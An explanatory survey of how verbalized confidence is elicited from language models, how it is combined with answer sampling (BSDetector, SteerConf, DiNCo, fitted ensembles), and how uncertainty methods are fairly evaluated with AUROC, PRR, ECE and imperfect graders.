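Most published prompts are variations on six. The wordings below are condensed, and the replies are invented.

| Method | Sample prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "Answer the question and give the probability (0 to 1) that you are right." | Atlanta, 0.95 |
| Number in a second turn | After the answer: "How likely is this answer to be right? Reply with a number only." | 0.90 |
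| Reasoning first | "Think the question through step by step, then give an answer and your confidence in it." | (reasoning) Atlanta, 0.95 |
| Several candidates (TopK) | "Give your two best guesses, each with the probability that it is right." | Atlanta, 0.90; Athens, 0.20 |
| Full distribution (VPD) | "List up to four possible answers and 'None of the above'. Their probabilities must add up to 1." | Atlanta, 0.85; Athens, 0.10; none, 0.05 |
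| Hedging phrase | "Answer, then choose one: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost no chance." | Atlanta, almost certain |

Asking the model for its confidence in a second turn separates answering from judging. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, separate the two further by giving the model the question and the proposed answer in a new chat. They reason that people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own.

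The model can also reason through the problem before it states its confidence. Xiong and colleagues also tried asking for a confidence in every step and multiplying the results, so that five steps at 95% each give 77%. More reasoning does not reliably improve the confidence estimates. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, saw no noticeable improvement in calibration when GPT-3.5 reasoned first. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, found that the long reasoning of newer models made their confidence estimates worse in most cases.

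Tian and colleagues introduced TopK, which asks the model for several guesses and a probability for each, then keeps the guess with the highest probability. The method draws on psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident when they considered alternatives. The prompt doesn't ensure that the probabilities are consistent with each other, and Wang and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of two competing guesses add up to 110%.

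Wang and Zhang's own method, verbalized probability distribution (VPD), requires the probabilities the model gives its answers to sum to 1. On open-ended questions, the model also assigns a probability to "None of the above", which covers every answer it did not list. In their comparison, Wang and Zhang ignore this option when they pick the answer to show. If the option has the highest probability, the answer shown has a confidence of at most 50%.

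Hedging phrases have to be converted into numbers, and Tian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first used a survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second gave each phrase the share of right answers it had accompanied on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the second conversion cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.148 to 0.028. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. The ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed, because a new conversion can only affect it by changing the order of the phrases.

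### The first tests

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and on all of TruthfulQA. Their main point of comparison was agreement: they sampled ten answers and took the share of the most common one as its confidence. They measured calibration with ECE and ranking with the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage. They call this area AUC, but it is not the AUROC of other papers. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

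| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | AUC, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.950 | 0.219 | 0.820 | 0.445 | 0.462 |
| Number with the answer | 0.024 | 0.937 | 0.201 | 0.843 | 0.350 | 0.622 |
| TopK, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.056 | 0.815 | 0.198 | 0.619 |

The paper became known for showing that a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than agreement between sampled answers did, often with half the calibration error or less. AUC matters more for abstention, and it differs little between the methods on TriviaQA and SciQ. On SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one removed almost three quarters of the calibration error but slightly worsened the ranking of answers by confidence.

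TruthfulQA is the exception, probably because a model may repeat a popular misconception in every sample. GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, which is some evidence that asking can catch errors that sampling misses. But AUC also rises when the answers improve, and the methods do not always return the same answer, so the gap does not only reflect how well each method ranks answers by confidence.

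Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked five models to give a numerical confidence with each answer on eight datasets, most of which required reasoning or professional knowledge. The average AUROC was 51% for GPT-3, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 63% for GPT-4, where random numbers would give 50%. Agreement among sampled answers worked much better. With GPT-3.5 on five of the datasets, the average AUROC was 56% for confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning and 73% for agreement among five samples. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the figures were 55% and 93%.

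The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues mostly tested factual questions and emphasized calibration, while Xiong and colleagues mostly tested reasoning tasks and also looked at ranking.

### Why stated confidence ranks answers poorly

Stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale. Xiong and colleagues found that most were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, likewise found that ratings from 0 to 100 tended to be above 90.

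Bunching produces ties. Suppose the nurses' ten questions, of which the model gets six right, come back with these confidences:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The hospital can answer all ten questions, only the eight with 95% confidence, or none. Answering the eight gives a selective accuracy of 62.5%, barely above the 60% from answering all ten. Of the 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 16 are tied in confidence, and the AUROC is 0.54 if each tie counts as half.

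When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, it solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was good, at only 0.064, but the confidence scores could not help identify errors because they were all the same.

The wording of the prompt also changes the confidence a model states. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to count objects. With an ordinary prompt, answers given at 100% confidence were right only about half the time. After they added an instruction to be very cautious and give most answers a low confidence, about 90% of the answers at 100% confidence were right, as were about 10% of the answers at 10% confidence. The AUROC also rose by 29%, which shows that the instruction changed how the answers ranked by confidence and didn't just lower every number equally. A threshold chosen with one prompt is therefore unsafe with another,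 even for the same model. Wang and Zhang also warn that a stated number may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

### Newer models and better prompts

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, all of them older than the leading models of late 2026. They used three multiple-choice sets (two of medical questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) and two open-ended ones, HotpotQA and a set of clinical cases. All prompts asked for reasoning first, and TopK asked for two guesses. These are the average AUROCs:

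| Model and questions | One number | TopK | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open-ended | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.731 |
| GPT-5-mini, all five sets | 0.760 | 0.768 | 0.778 |

These scores are well above those Xiong and colleagues measured in 2023, though the questions were different. Even a single stated confidence from GPT-5-mini scored 0.840 on HotpotQA. The choice of prompt mattered a good deal for GPT-4.1 but much less for GPT-5-mini.

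Overconfidence persists on hard questions. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 42% of the questions in MedXpertQA, the harder of the two medical sets. Its ECE was 0.564, which suggests an average stated confidence close to 98%, and its AUROC was 0.551. VPD raised the AUROC to 0.656 and roughly halved the ECE. This is worrying for a hospital because stated confidence is least useful on the specialist questions where a nurse most needs a warning.

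To see why VPD helps, Wang and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. Without "None of the above", AUROC on open-ended questions fell from 0.718 to 0.688 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.681 to 0.597 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Without the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.680 on multiple choice. On open-ended questions it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.733, but calibration got worse in both settings. The rule clearly helps when the options are known, but on open-ended questions it may improve only calibration.

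VPD assumes that the model can produce plausible alternatives, which is hard when a chain of calculations leads to one result. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's AUROC was 0.741 when it gave a single confidence number and 0.653 with VPD. Its accuracy also fell, from 73% to 67%. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses a version of the prompt for mathematics in which every candidate must be a value or a short exact answer, but specifying the format does not help the model come up with alternatives.

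### Asking several times

Repeated verbalization combines stated confidence with sampling. It works with any of the six prompts:

1. The software sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero. Each reply contains an answer and a confidence.
2. It groups the answers that have the same meaning.
3. It combines the confidences in each group into one score.
4. It shows an answer from the group with the highest score and uses that score to decide whether to abstain.

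Suppose five replies to the Olympics question are "Atlanta" (0.90), "Atlanta, Georgia" (0.80), "The city of Atlanta" (0.85), "Athens" (0.95) and "Atlanta" (0.85). The four Atlanta confidences add up to 3.40, and all five to 4.35. The third step can then go in at least three ways:

| Rule | Atlanta | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean within the group | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Group total divided by the number of replies | 0.68 | 0.19 |
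| Group total divided by the total of all confidences | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Taking the mean within the group ignores the group's size, so one overconfident answer can outscore four that agree. Dividing the group's total confidence by the number of all replies multiplies its mean confidence by its share of the replies, here 0.85 × 0.8, so disagreement and low stated confidence both reduce the score.

Xiong and colleagues use the last rule in the table. For an answer $\tilde{Y}$ and $M$ sampled pairs of an answer $\hat{Y}_i$ and a confidence $C_i$, it is

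$$C_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}\, C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}.$$

If all five replies agree, the rule gives a score of 1 whether the model states 95% confidence each time or 30%. It therefore discards the stated confidence when agreement can't distinguish a correct answer from an error repeated in every reply.

It is not clear which rule Wang and Zhang applied. They describe averaging the confidences within each group and choosing the group with the highest average, which fits the first row of the table. But they also attribute some of their results to the fact that a few inconsistent replies can noticeably lower the score, which fits the second row. Anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers can check the code they released.

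Whichever rule it was, repetition helped. These are their average AUROCs in percent on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, for two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini:

| Prompt | Asked once | Asked five times |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, then a number | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| TopK, two guesses | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| VPD | 77.1 | 82.5 |
| Hedging phrase | 69.8 | 79.0 |

Repeating the question helped more than improving the prompt, and it narrowed the differences in results between prompts. The exact form of the prompt therefore matters less for a user who can make five calls, but with only one call, VPD is probably the better choice for factual questions.

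Repetition helps on average, but it can make results worse in individual cases. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, repeating the VPD prompt lowered the AUROC from 80.3% to 72.7%. When the prompt asked for a single number after reasoning, repeating it raised the ECE on the same questions from 1 to 11 percentage points. GPT-5-mini gets about 95% of the CoQA questions right, so its high confidence was justified when it answered once. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few odd replies then pulled the combined score too low. Unlike agreement scores, repeated verbalization did not improve steadily when they drew more samples from Qwen3-4B.

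Adding stated confidence to a vote among sampled answers can make the results worse. Xiong and colleagues tested their rule for combining the two on GPT-4, with TopK prompts and six datasets. The rule ranked answers better than plain agreement on five datasets, but on GSM8K its AUROC was 41%, worse than chance, while plain agreement reached 84%. Both methods averaged 66.9% across the six datasets. On MMLU-Pro with up to 16 samples, Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by a single stated confidence gave worse results than counting votes, while weighting by VPD confidences gave better ones.

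Another option is to keep the order of the guesses and ignore the numbers. Xiong and colleagues' Pair-Rank takes several TopK replies and looks for the probabilities $P$ that best explain which guesses come first, on the assumption that answer $u$ precedes answer $v$ with probability

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}.$$

With GPT-4 it reduced the average ECE from 12.0 percentage points for plain agreement to 6.9. The AUROC barely moved, at 67.6%.

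### BSDetector: adding a self-check

Other methods measure agreement and stated confidence separately and combine them with a fixed formula. Three of them, BSDetector, SteerConf and DiNCo, work on open-ended questions. Hybrids of this kind were among the stronger methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison. T3 and UF are built for multiple choice and use the known list of options instead.

BSDetector, by Chen and Mueller, starts from an answer $y$ generated at temperature 0. The software then draws five more answers at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for reasoning first, and compares each with $y$. The agreement part is

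$$O = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(0.8\, s_i + 0.2\, r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is a similarity based on whether an NLI model finds a contradiction, and $r_i$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The exact match is there because NLI models can be unreliable on one-word answers.

For the self-check, the software shows the model its own answer and asks in two differently worded questions whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain. These replies count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and their average is $S$. Chen and Mueller chose three options over a scale from 0 to 100 because of the bunching above 90. The final confidence is

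$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S.$$

The self-check can help the method detect consistent errors. If all samples agree on a wrong treaty date, $O$ is 1. The confidence is then 1 if the model rates the date correct in both follow-up questions, and 0.70, the lowest possible value, if it rates the date incorrect in both. An answer that only three of the five samples support, but that the model rates correct twice, gets 0.72. BSDetector would therefore rank the date that the model twice rated incorrect just below an answer that two samples contradict.

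A hospital could change the weights if consistent errors were its main concern. Chen and Mueller advise a larger first weight (0.7 here) for models that assess themselves well, but this seems to be a mistake, because a larger first weight gives the self-check less influence in their formula.

### SteerConf: pushing the confidence up and down

SteerConf, from Zhou and colleagues, uses the sensitivity to wording. It asks each question with five prompts: very cautious, cautious, neutral, confident and very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which compares its method with SteerConf, prints the instructions in full. The cautious prompt warns against giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and the confident prompt warns against giving a right answer with low confidence. The very cautious prompt also tells the model to state low confidence in almost everything,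 and the very confident prompt tells it to state high confidence in almost everything.

Zhou and colleagues reason that a confidence which hardly moves under this pressure is more trustworthy. From the five confidences the software computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. It also computes $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$, the share of the most common answer. The score is

$$C = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \kappa_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}.$$

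Suppose all five prompts produce "Atlanta", with confidences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.22, so $\kappa_{\text{conf}}$ is 0.78 and the score is 0.62. If one prompt had produced "Athens" instead, $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ would be 0.8 and the score 0.49.

The two factors add information that a single number lacks, and they break many ties. But neither can exceed 1, so they can only lower the mean. They also penalize a model for following instructions. If the model followed the very cautious prompt more closely and stated 0.10 instead of 0.40, the score would drop from 0.62 to 0.50, even though its knowledge of the Olympics would be the same.

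Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5-mini. On CoQA, 96% of the answers that SteerConf selected were right, but the ECE was 44 percentage points, which puts the average confidence near 52%. Wang and Zhang attribute this gap to excessive sensitivity to the most cautious prompt. The AUROC was still 78%, so the scores could still be used to rank answers. Applying a threshold set for another model would have withheld many correct answers.

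SteerConf also has a rule for choosing which of the five answers to show. It finds where the final score falls between the lowest and highest stated confidence and takes the answer from the corresponding prompt. The rule divides by the difference between those two confidences, so an implementation needs a fallback for when all five are equal.

### DiNCo: comparing the answer with its rivals

A model that is 90% sure of Atlanta should not also be 60% sure of Athens. DiNCo, short for distractor-normalized coherence, tests for this kind of inconsistency. The software collects several candidate answers with a confidence for each, picks the one with the highest confidence, $y$, and treats the others as its rivals, $D$. It then divides the confidence in $y$ by the total:

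$$N = \frac{C(y)}{\max\!\Big(1,\; C(y) + \sum_{y' \in D} w(y')\,C(y')\Big)}$$

The weight $w(y')$ comes from an NLI model and is the product of two factors. The first shrinks when several rivals mean the same thing, so "Athens" and "Athens, Greece" do not count twice. The second shrinks when a rival does not contradict the chosen answer, so "Atlanta, Georgia" does not count against "Atlanta". The final score is the average of $N$ and the agreement among ordinary samples.

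If the model gives confidences of 0.90 for Atlanta, 0.60 for Athens and 0.30 for Los Angeles, and both rivals have full weight, the total is 1.80 and $N$ is 0.50. If four out of five samples agree on Atlanta, the final score is 0.65. If the model had given each rival only 0.05, the total would have been 1, $N$ would have stayed at 0.90, and the score would have been 0.85.

Dividing by the total spreads out confidences that would otherwise bunch near the top, which is the method's main attraction. The agreement half also helps. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), which introduced DiNCo, the full method had an AUC of 0.786 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 0.729 for the normalized confidence alone. The paper lists a black-box variant separately, so these figures are better evidence that the agreement half helps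 than of the results to expect from text alone. Wang and Zhang tested a simplified version that gets all five candidates from one TopK-style prompt.

DiNCo depends on the model listing plausible rivals. If the model lists only implausible ones and gives them little confidence, a wrong answer keeps its full score. A defensible answer can also score too low when the question has more than one. For the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win, a model could reasonably give both 2017 and 2018 a confidence of 0.9. An NLI model would probably judge the two years contradictory, and $N$ would fall to 0.5, even though most people would accept either answer.

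### Learning from graded answers

The weights in BSDetector and DiNCo are the same for every model and every kind of question. An organization that has questions with known answers can fit its own. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, propose an adjustable ensemble of this kind. The software first puts every component score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more confident, and then takes a weighted average:

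$$C = \sum_{m} w_m C_m, \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

A weighted confidence score can combine semantic agreement, word overlap and a confidence stated by the model or by a second model acting as judge. The user grades a set of answers and searches for the weights that work best on them, such as those with the highest AUROC. If the model states 100% for every answer, giving weight to its stated confidence cannot improve the ranking.

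Another method, APRICOT, trains a separate model to predict confidence from the question and the language model's answer. It groups similar questions and uses the share of correct answers in each group as the training target. The separate model can therefore learn patterns that no single reply shows, such as a language model's weakness on questions about drug interactions.

Those who can train the answering model have a more direct route. Wang and colleagues used a reward from earlier research,

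$$r = y - (c - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01. For Qwen3-4B with a single stated number, training raised the average AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.645 to 0.742 but lowered it on multiple choice from 0.658 to 0.624. With VPD it rose in both settings, to 0.748 and 0.705. The customer of a closed model usually cannot do this, and depends on whatever the developer's training has done to the stated numbers.

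Fitted weights are specific to the model, prompt and questions used to fit them, so changing any of these is a reason to refit them. The number of wrong answers in the graded set matters as much as the set's size. If a model gets 95% of 200 questions right, the set contains only ten errors, and a few unusual ones can shift the relative weights of agreement and stated confidence.

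## Testing methods against each other fairly

Anyone who chooses between agreement and stated confidence, or fits weights to combine them, needs a way to measure which score is better. Researchers use several measures, and these can rank different methods first on the same answers. The ranking can also change with the grading, the prompt wording, the handling of ties, or chance.

### Measures of ranking

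A rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as a system abstains more. The software removes the answer with the highest uncertainty, records the accuracy of the rest, and repeats until one answer is left. The curve rises if the uncertainty score is useful, whereas removing answers in random order keeps it flat, on average, at the model's overall accuracy. Some researchers draw the same information as a risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by coverage. If answers are simply right or wrong, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy.

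The area under the rejection curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. It depends heavily on the model, since even a random score gets 0.95 if the model is right 95% of the time. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this. Vashurin and colleagues define it as

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}},$$

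where each AUC is the area under a rejection curve and the oracle is an imaginary score that puts all the best answers first. PRR is 0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for a score that tends to reject the better answers.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. For $n_1$ right answers $i$ and $n_0$ wrong answers $j$ with confidences $c$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbb{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Big).$$

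AUROC requires each answer to be graded right or wrong, whereas PRR also works with partial credit. When a grading program returns a score such as 0.6, researchers must choose a cutoff for counting an answer as right before they can compute AUROC. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have set this cutoff arbitrarily, which makes AUROCs from different papers hard to compare.

### Ten answers and two winners

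Suppose two methods score the same ten answers, six correct (C) and four wrong (W). Sorted from most to least confident, the answers are:

- Method A: C C C W C C W C W W
- Method B: W C C C C C C W W W

In method A's order, the correct answers outrank the wrong ones in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Method B gets 18 pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. PRR requires the selective accuracy at every level of coverage:

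| Coverage | Method A | Method B | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 40% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 60% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| 70% | 71% | 86% | 86% |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Mean** | **81.1%** | **64.2%** | **88.7%** |

A random order averages 60%, so A's PRR is (81.1 − 60)/(88.7 − 60) = 0.74 and B's is 0.15. A's PRR is far higher, but a hospital that wants its assistant to answer 70% of questions should prefer B, which is right 86% of the time at that coverage, compared with 71% for A.

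The two methods tie at six of the ten coverage levels. A's large lead in PRR comes entirely from the three lowest, where the system would answer almost no questions. B's most confident answer is wrong, and that error counts at every coverage level, most heavily when the system gives few other answers. Swapping B's two most confident answers would raise its PRR from 0.15 to 0.50, but its AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.79.

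The effect is smaller in a realistic test but doesn't disappear. If 500 answers are ranked perfectly and 70% of them are correct, moving one wrong answer to the top lowers PRR from 1 to about 0.95 and AUROC from 1 to 0.993.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize the area under the risk-coverage curve for this overweighting of confident errors, which they trace to averaging error rates calculated only over the accepted answers. Their alternative, generalized risk, is the number of wrong answers given divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the system abstained. Averaged over the ten levels, it is 0.14 for A and 0.16 for B, much closer than their PRRs. When two methods score the same answers, this average ranks them exactly as AUROC does, but it also improves when the model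 makes fewer mistakes. In tests of 13 confidence scores for classifiers, replacing the area under the risk-coverage curve with this average substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

Whether the extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. A company that publishes only its model's most confident 5% of answers without review cares about those errors, and PRR reflects them better than AUROC does. A researcher who doesn't know how others will set the threshold has more reason to use AUROC or generalized risk. For a system with a fixed coverage, selective accuracy at that coverage is the most relevant number. The hospital should fix its coverage level before it sees the results, because almost any method will look best at some level if there are enough to choose from.

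### Calibration is a separate test

None of these ranking measures depends on the size of the scores. Wang and Zhang therefore use AUROC as their main measure for comparing agreement scores, many of which aren't probabilities. They use two other measures for calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, gives more weight to fuller bins:

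$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose method A gives its ten answers confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90. The order is good, but the average confidence is 94.5% and the accuracy is 60%. The software can multiply each confidence by 10 and subtract 8.9, so that they run from 1.0 down to 0.1. For comparison, a useless method might give every answer a confidence of 0.6. The table uses two bins for ECE, divided at 0.55.

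| Confidences | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Method A, stretched to 1.0 to 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The useless method has perfect calibration and beats the original version of A on the Brier score, which combines calibration and ranking in one number. For this reason, Traub and colleagues reject the Brier score as a measure of abstention.

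Stretching the scores corrected most of A's miscalibration but kept the answers in the same order, so a threshold of 0.6 on the new scale accepts the same five answers as 0.95 on the old one. A poorly calibrated method can therefore still abstain well, if someone sets the threshold using graded answers and doesn't assume that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being correct.

Some rescaling methods change the order of the scores. Vashurin and colleagues compare two methods fitted to graded answers. The first replaces each score with the average quality of the answers in its bin. This creates ties within each bin and can reverse the order of two bins if the higher-confidence bin happens to contain worse answers. The second fits a line of connected segments that always keeps the order, so calibration improves and PRR stays the same.

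ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of two, each of A's stretched confidences would fall in its own bin, and the ECE would be 0.33 instead of 0.05. Large test sets reduce this problem, but bins at rarely used confidence levels can still contain only a few answers.

Agreement scores need rescaling before their ECE is measured, so the result depends partly on the rescaling. Wang and Zhang tune their rescaling on 50 separate questions and treat the resulting ECE and Brier scores as secondary evidence. Stated confidences need no rescaling, so a calibration table that includes both types of score compares raw numbers with fitted ones.

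### When the grader makes mistakes

All these measures require knowing which answers are right. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main computational linguistics conferences and journals. Of these, 91% used automated grading, and only 23% of that group checked the grades against human ones. The most common grader was an LLM judge, a large language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. More than a quarter of the papers used word overlap with the reference.

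Some grading errors are harmless to the ranking of methods. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that if the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order intact. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

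where $q_1$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $q_0$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the test set has as many right answers as wrong ones and the grader errs on a share $p$ of both, this becomes $\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}(1-2p) + p$. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the same formula, and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives an equivalent result for balanced datasets.

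The formula shows why strong models are hard to test. Suppose a grader misjudges a random 5% of answers. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a true AUROC of 0.78 would be measured as about 0.74. A model that is right 95% of the time gives 25 wrong answers to 500 questions, and the grader also marks about 24 right answers as wrong. About half of the answers counted as errors are then correct, and the same true AUROC would be measured as about 0.64. The methods keep their order on average, but the gaps between them shrink by about half, so chance can more easily reverse the order.

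Errors that depend on the uncertainty score are more serious because they can help one method and hurt another. They occur when the grader and the method are both affected by the same irrelevant feature, such as length. Suppose the reference answer to the Olympics question is "Atlanta" and the model replies "The 1996 Summer Olympics were held in Atlanta". All of the reference appears in the reply, but only one of the reply's eight words appears in the reference. The usual version of ROUGE-L combines these two shares into a score of 0.22, so a grader with a common cutoff of 0.3 marks the answer wrong.

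A method that assigns higher uncertainty to longer answers will then appear to have detected an error. One such method uses the probability of the whole answer, which tends to fall with each added token. Even counting the answer's tokens will look useful.

Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty methods, seven graders, four question sets and four models of about seven billion parameters each. They asked for answers in "a single brief but complete sentence", which let length vary. Simple length counts were competitive with real uncertainty methods under graders based on word overlap or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but came last under LLM judges. The researchers also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with these best.

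*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a newer comparison, shows how much this can distort a ranking. When Mistral-7B answered questions from real web searches, semantic entropy ranked fourth of six methods under ROUGE-L grading and first under an LLM judge. The AUROC of perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, fell from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under the judge. That is a 31% drop, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. Giving the model five examples of short answers narrowed the gap between the two graders in most cases, probably because its replies then looked more like the references.

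Response length can be a real sign of hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of one model's shortest fifth of responses on one dataset contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of its longest fifth. Length alone did not explain the results of all the uncertainty methods, and their comparison remained stable when one LLM judge was replaced with another. The choice between word overlap and an LLM judge therefore seems to matter more than the choice of judge, at least in that test.

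### When the grader resembles the method

Grading by word overlap can also inflate the results of uncertainty scores that use word overlap. In the earlier treaty example, lexical uncertainty was low because the five samples differed only in the year. If the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1848" and none of the samples gives that year, overlap with the reference is still high, so the grader marks the answer right. The method then gets credit for being confident in a wrong answer, because both it and the grader give too little weight to the year. Santilli and colleagues' proof covers this case too, showing that the measured AUROC is too high if a grader is more likely to mark wrong answers as right when the method is confident.

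LLM judges can have the same problem. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, and suggest that writing style might influence both a judge's grades and a model's stated confidence. Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark may have a similar problem. They grade answers to open-ended questions with AlignScore, a model trained partly on natural language inference (NLI), and their strongest black-box scores use an NLI model to compare answers, so AlignScore and the NLI model could make some of the same mistakes. The effect may be small, since AlignScore agreed well with human raters in Santilli and colleagues' study, but a human check on the benchmark's own answers would be better evidence.

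To check how automated grading affects rankings, Ilia and Aziz had people grade 100 answers for each of 12 combinations of model and question type, ranked seven uncertainty methods by these grades, and repeated the ranking with automated graders. With poor automated graders, the method that ranked first with human grades often fell to between fourth and sixth place. Even good automated graders changed its rank. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human grades and lost 0.11 on average with good automated ones.

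Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading errors do the most harm to the most informative methods. Random errors would produce part of this pattern, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which lowers the highest ones most. But they can't explain why the AUROC of plain entropy, the worst method for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, rose from 0.67 with human grades to an average of 0.96 with poor graders, since random errors would have lowered it.

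Graders with nearly the same overall quality also produced quite different rankings of the uncertainty methods. High agreement with people is therefore not enough to justify a grader. Ilia and Aziz recommend grading a small sample by hand and checking whether the methods rank in the same order under both sets of grades.

Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a grader that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the grader and settings that most favored each method, and compared the results with an average over several LLM judges. Perplexity ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases under the average and 44% under the most favorable choices. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. To make such selection harder, they propose computing each method's AUROC with several judges and prompts, then averaging. Four judges roughly halved the variation that came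 from relying on one, and adding more beyond about ten helped little. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

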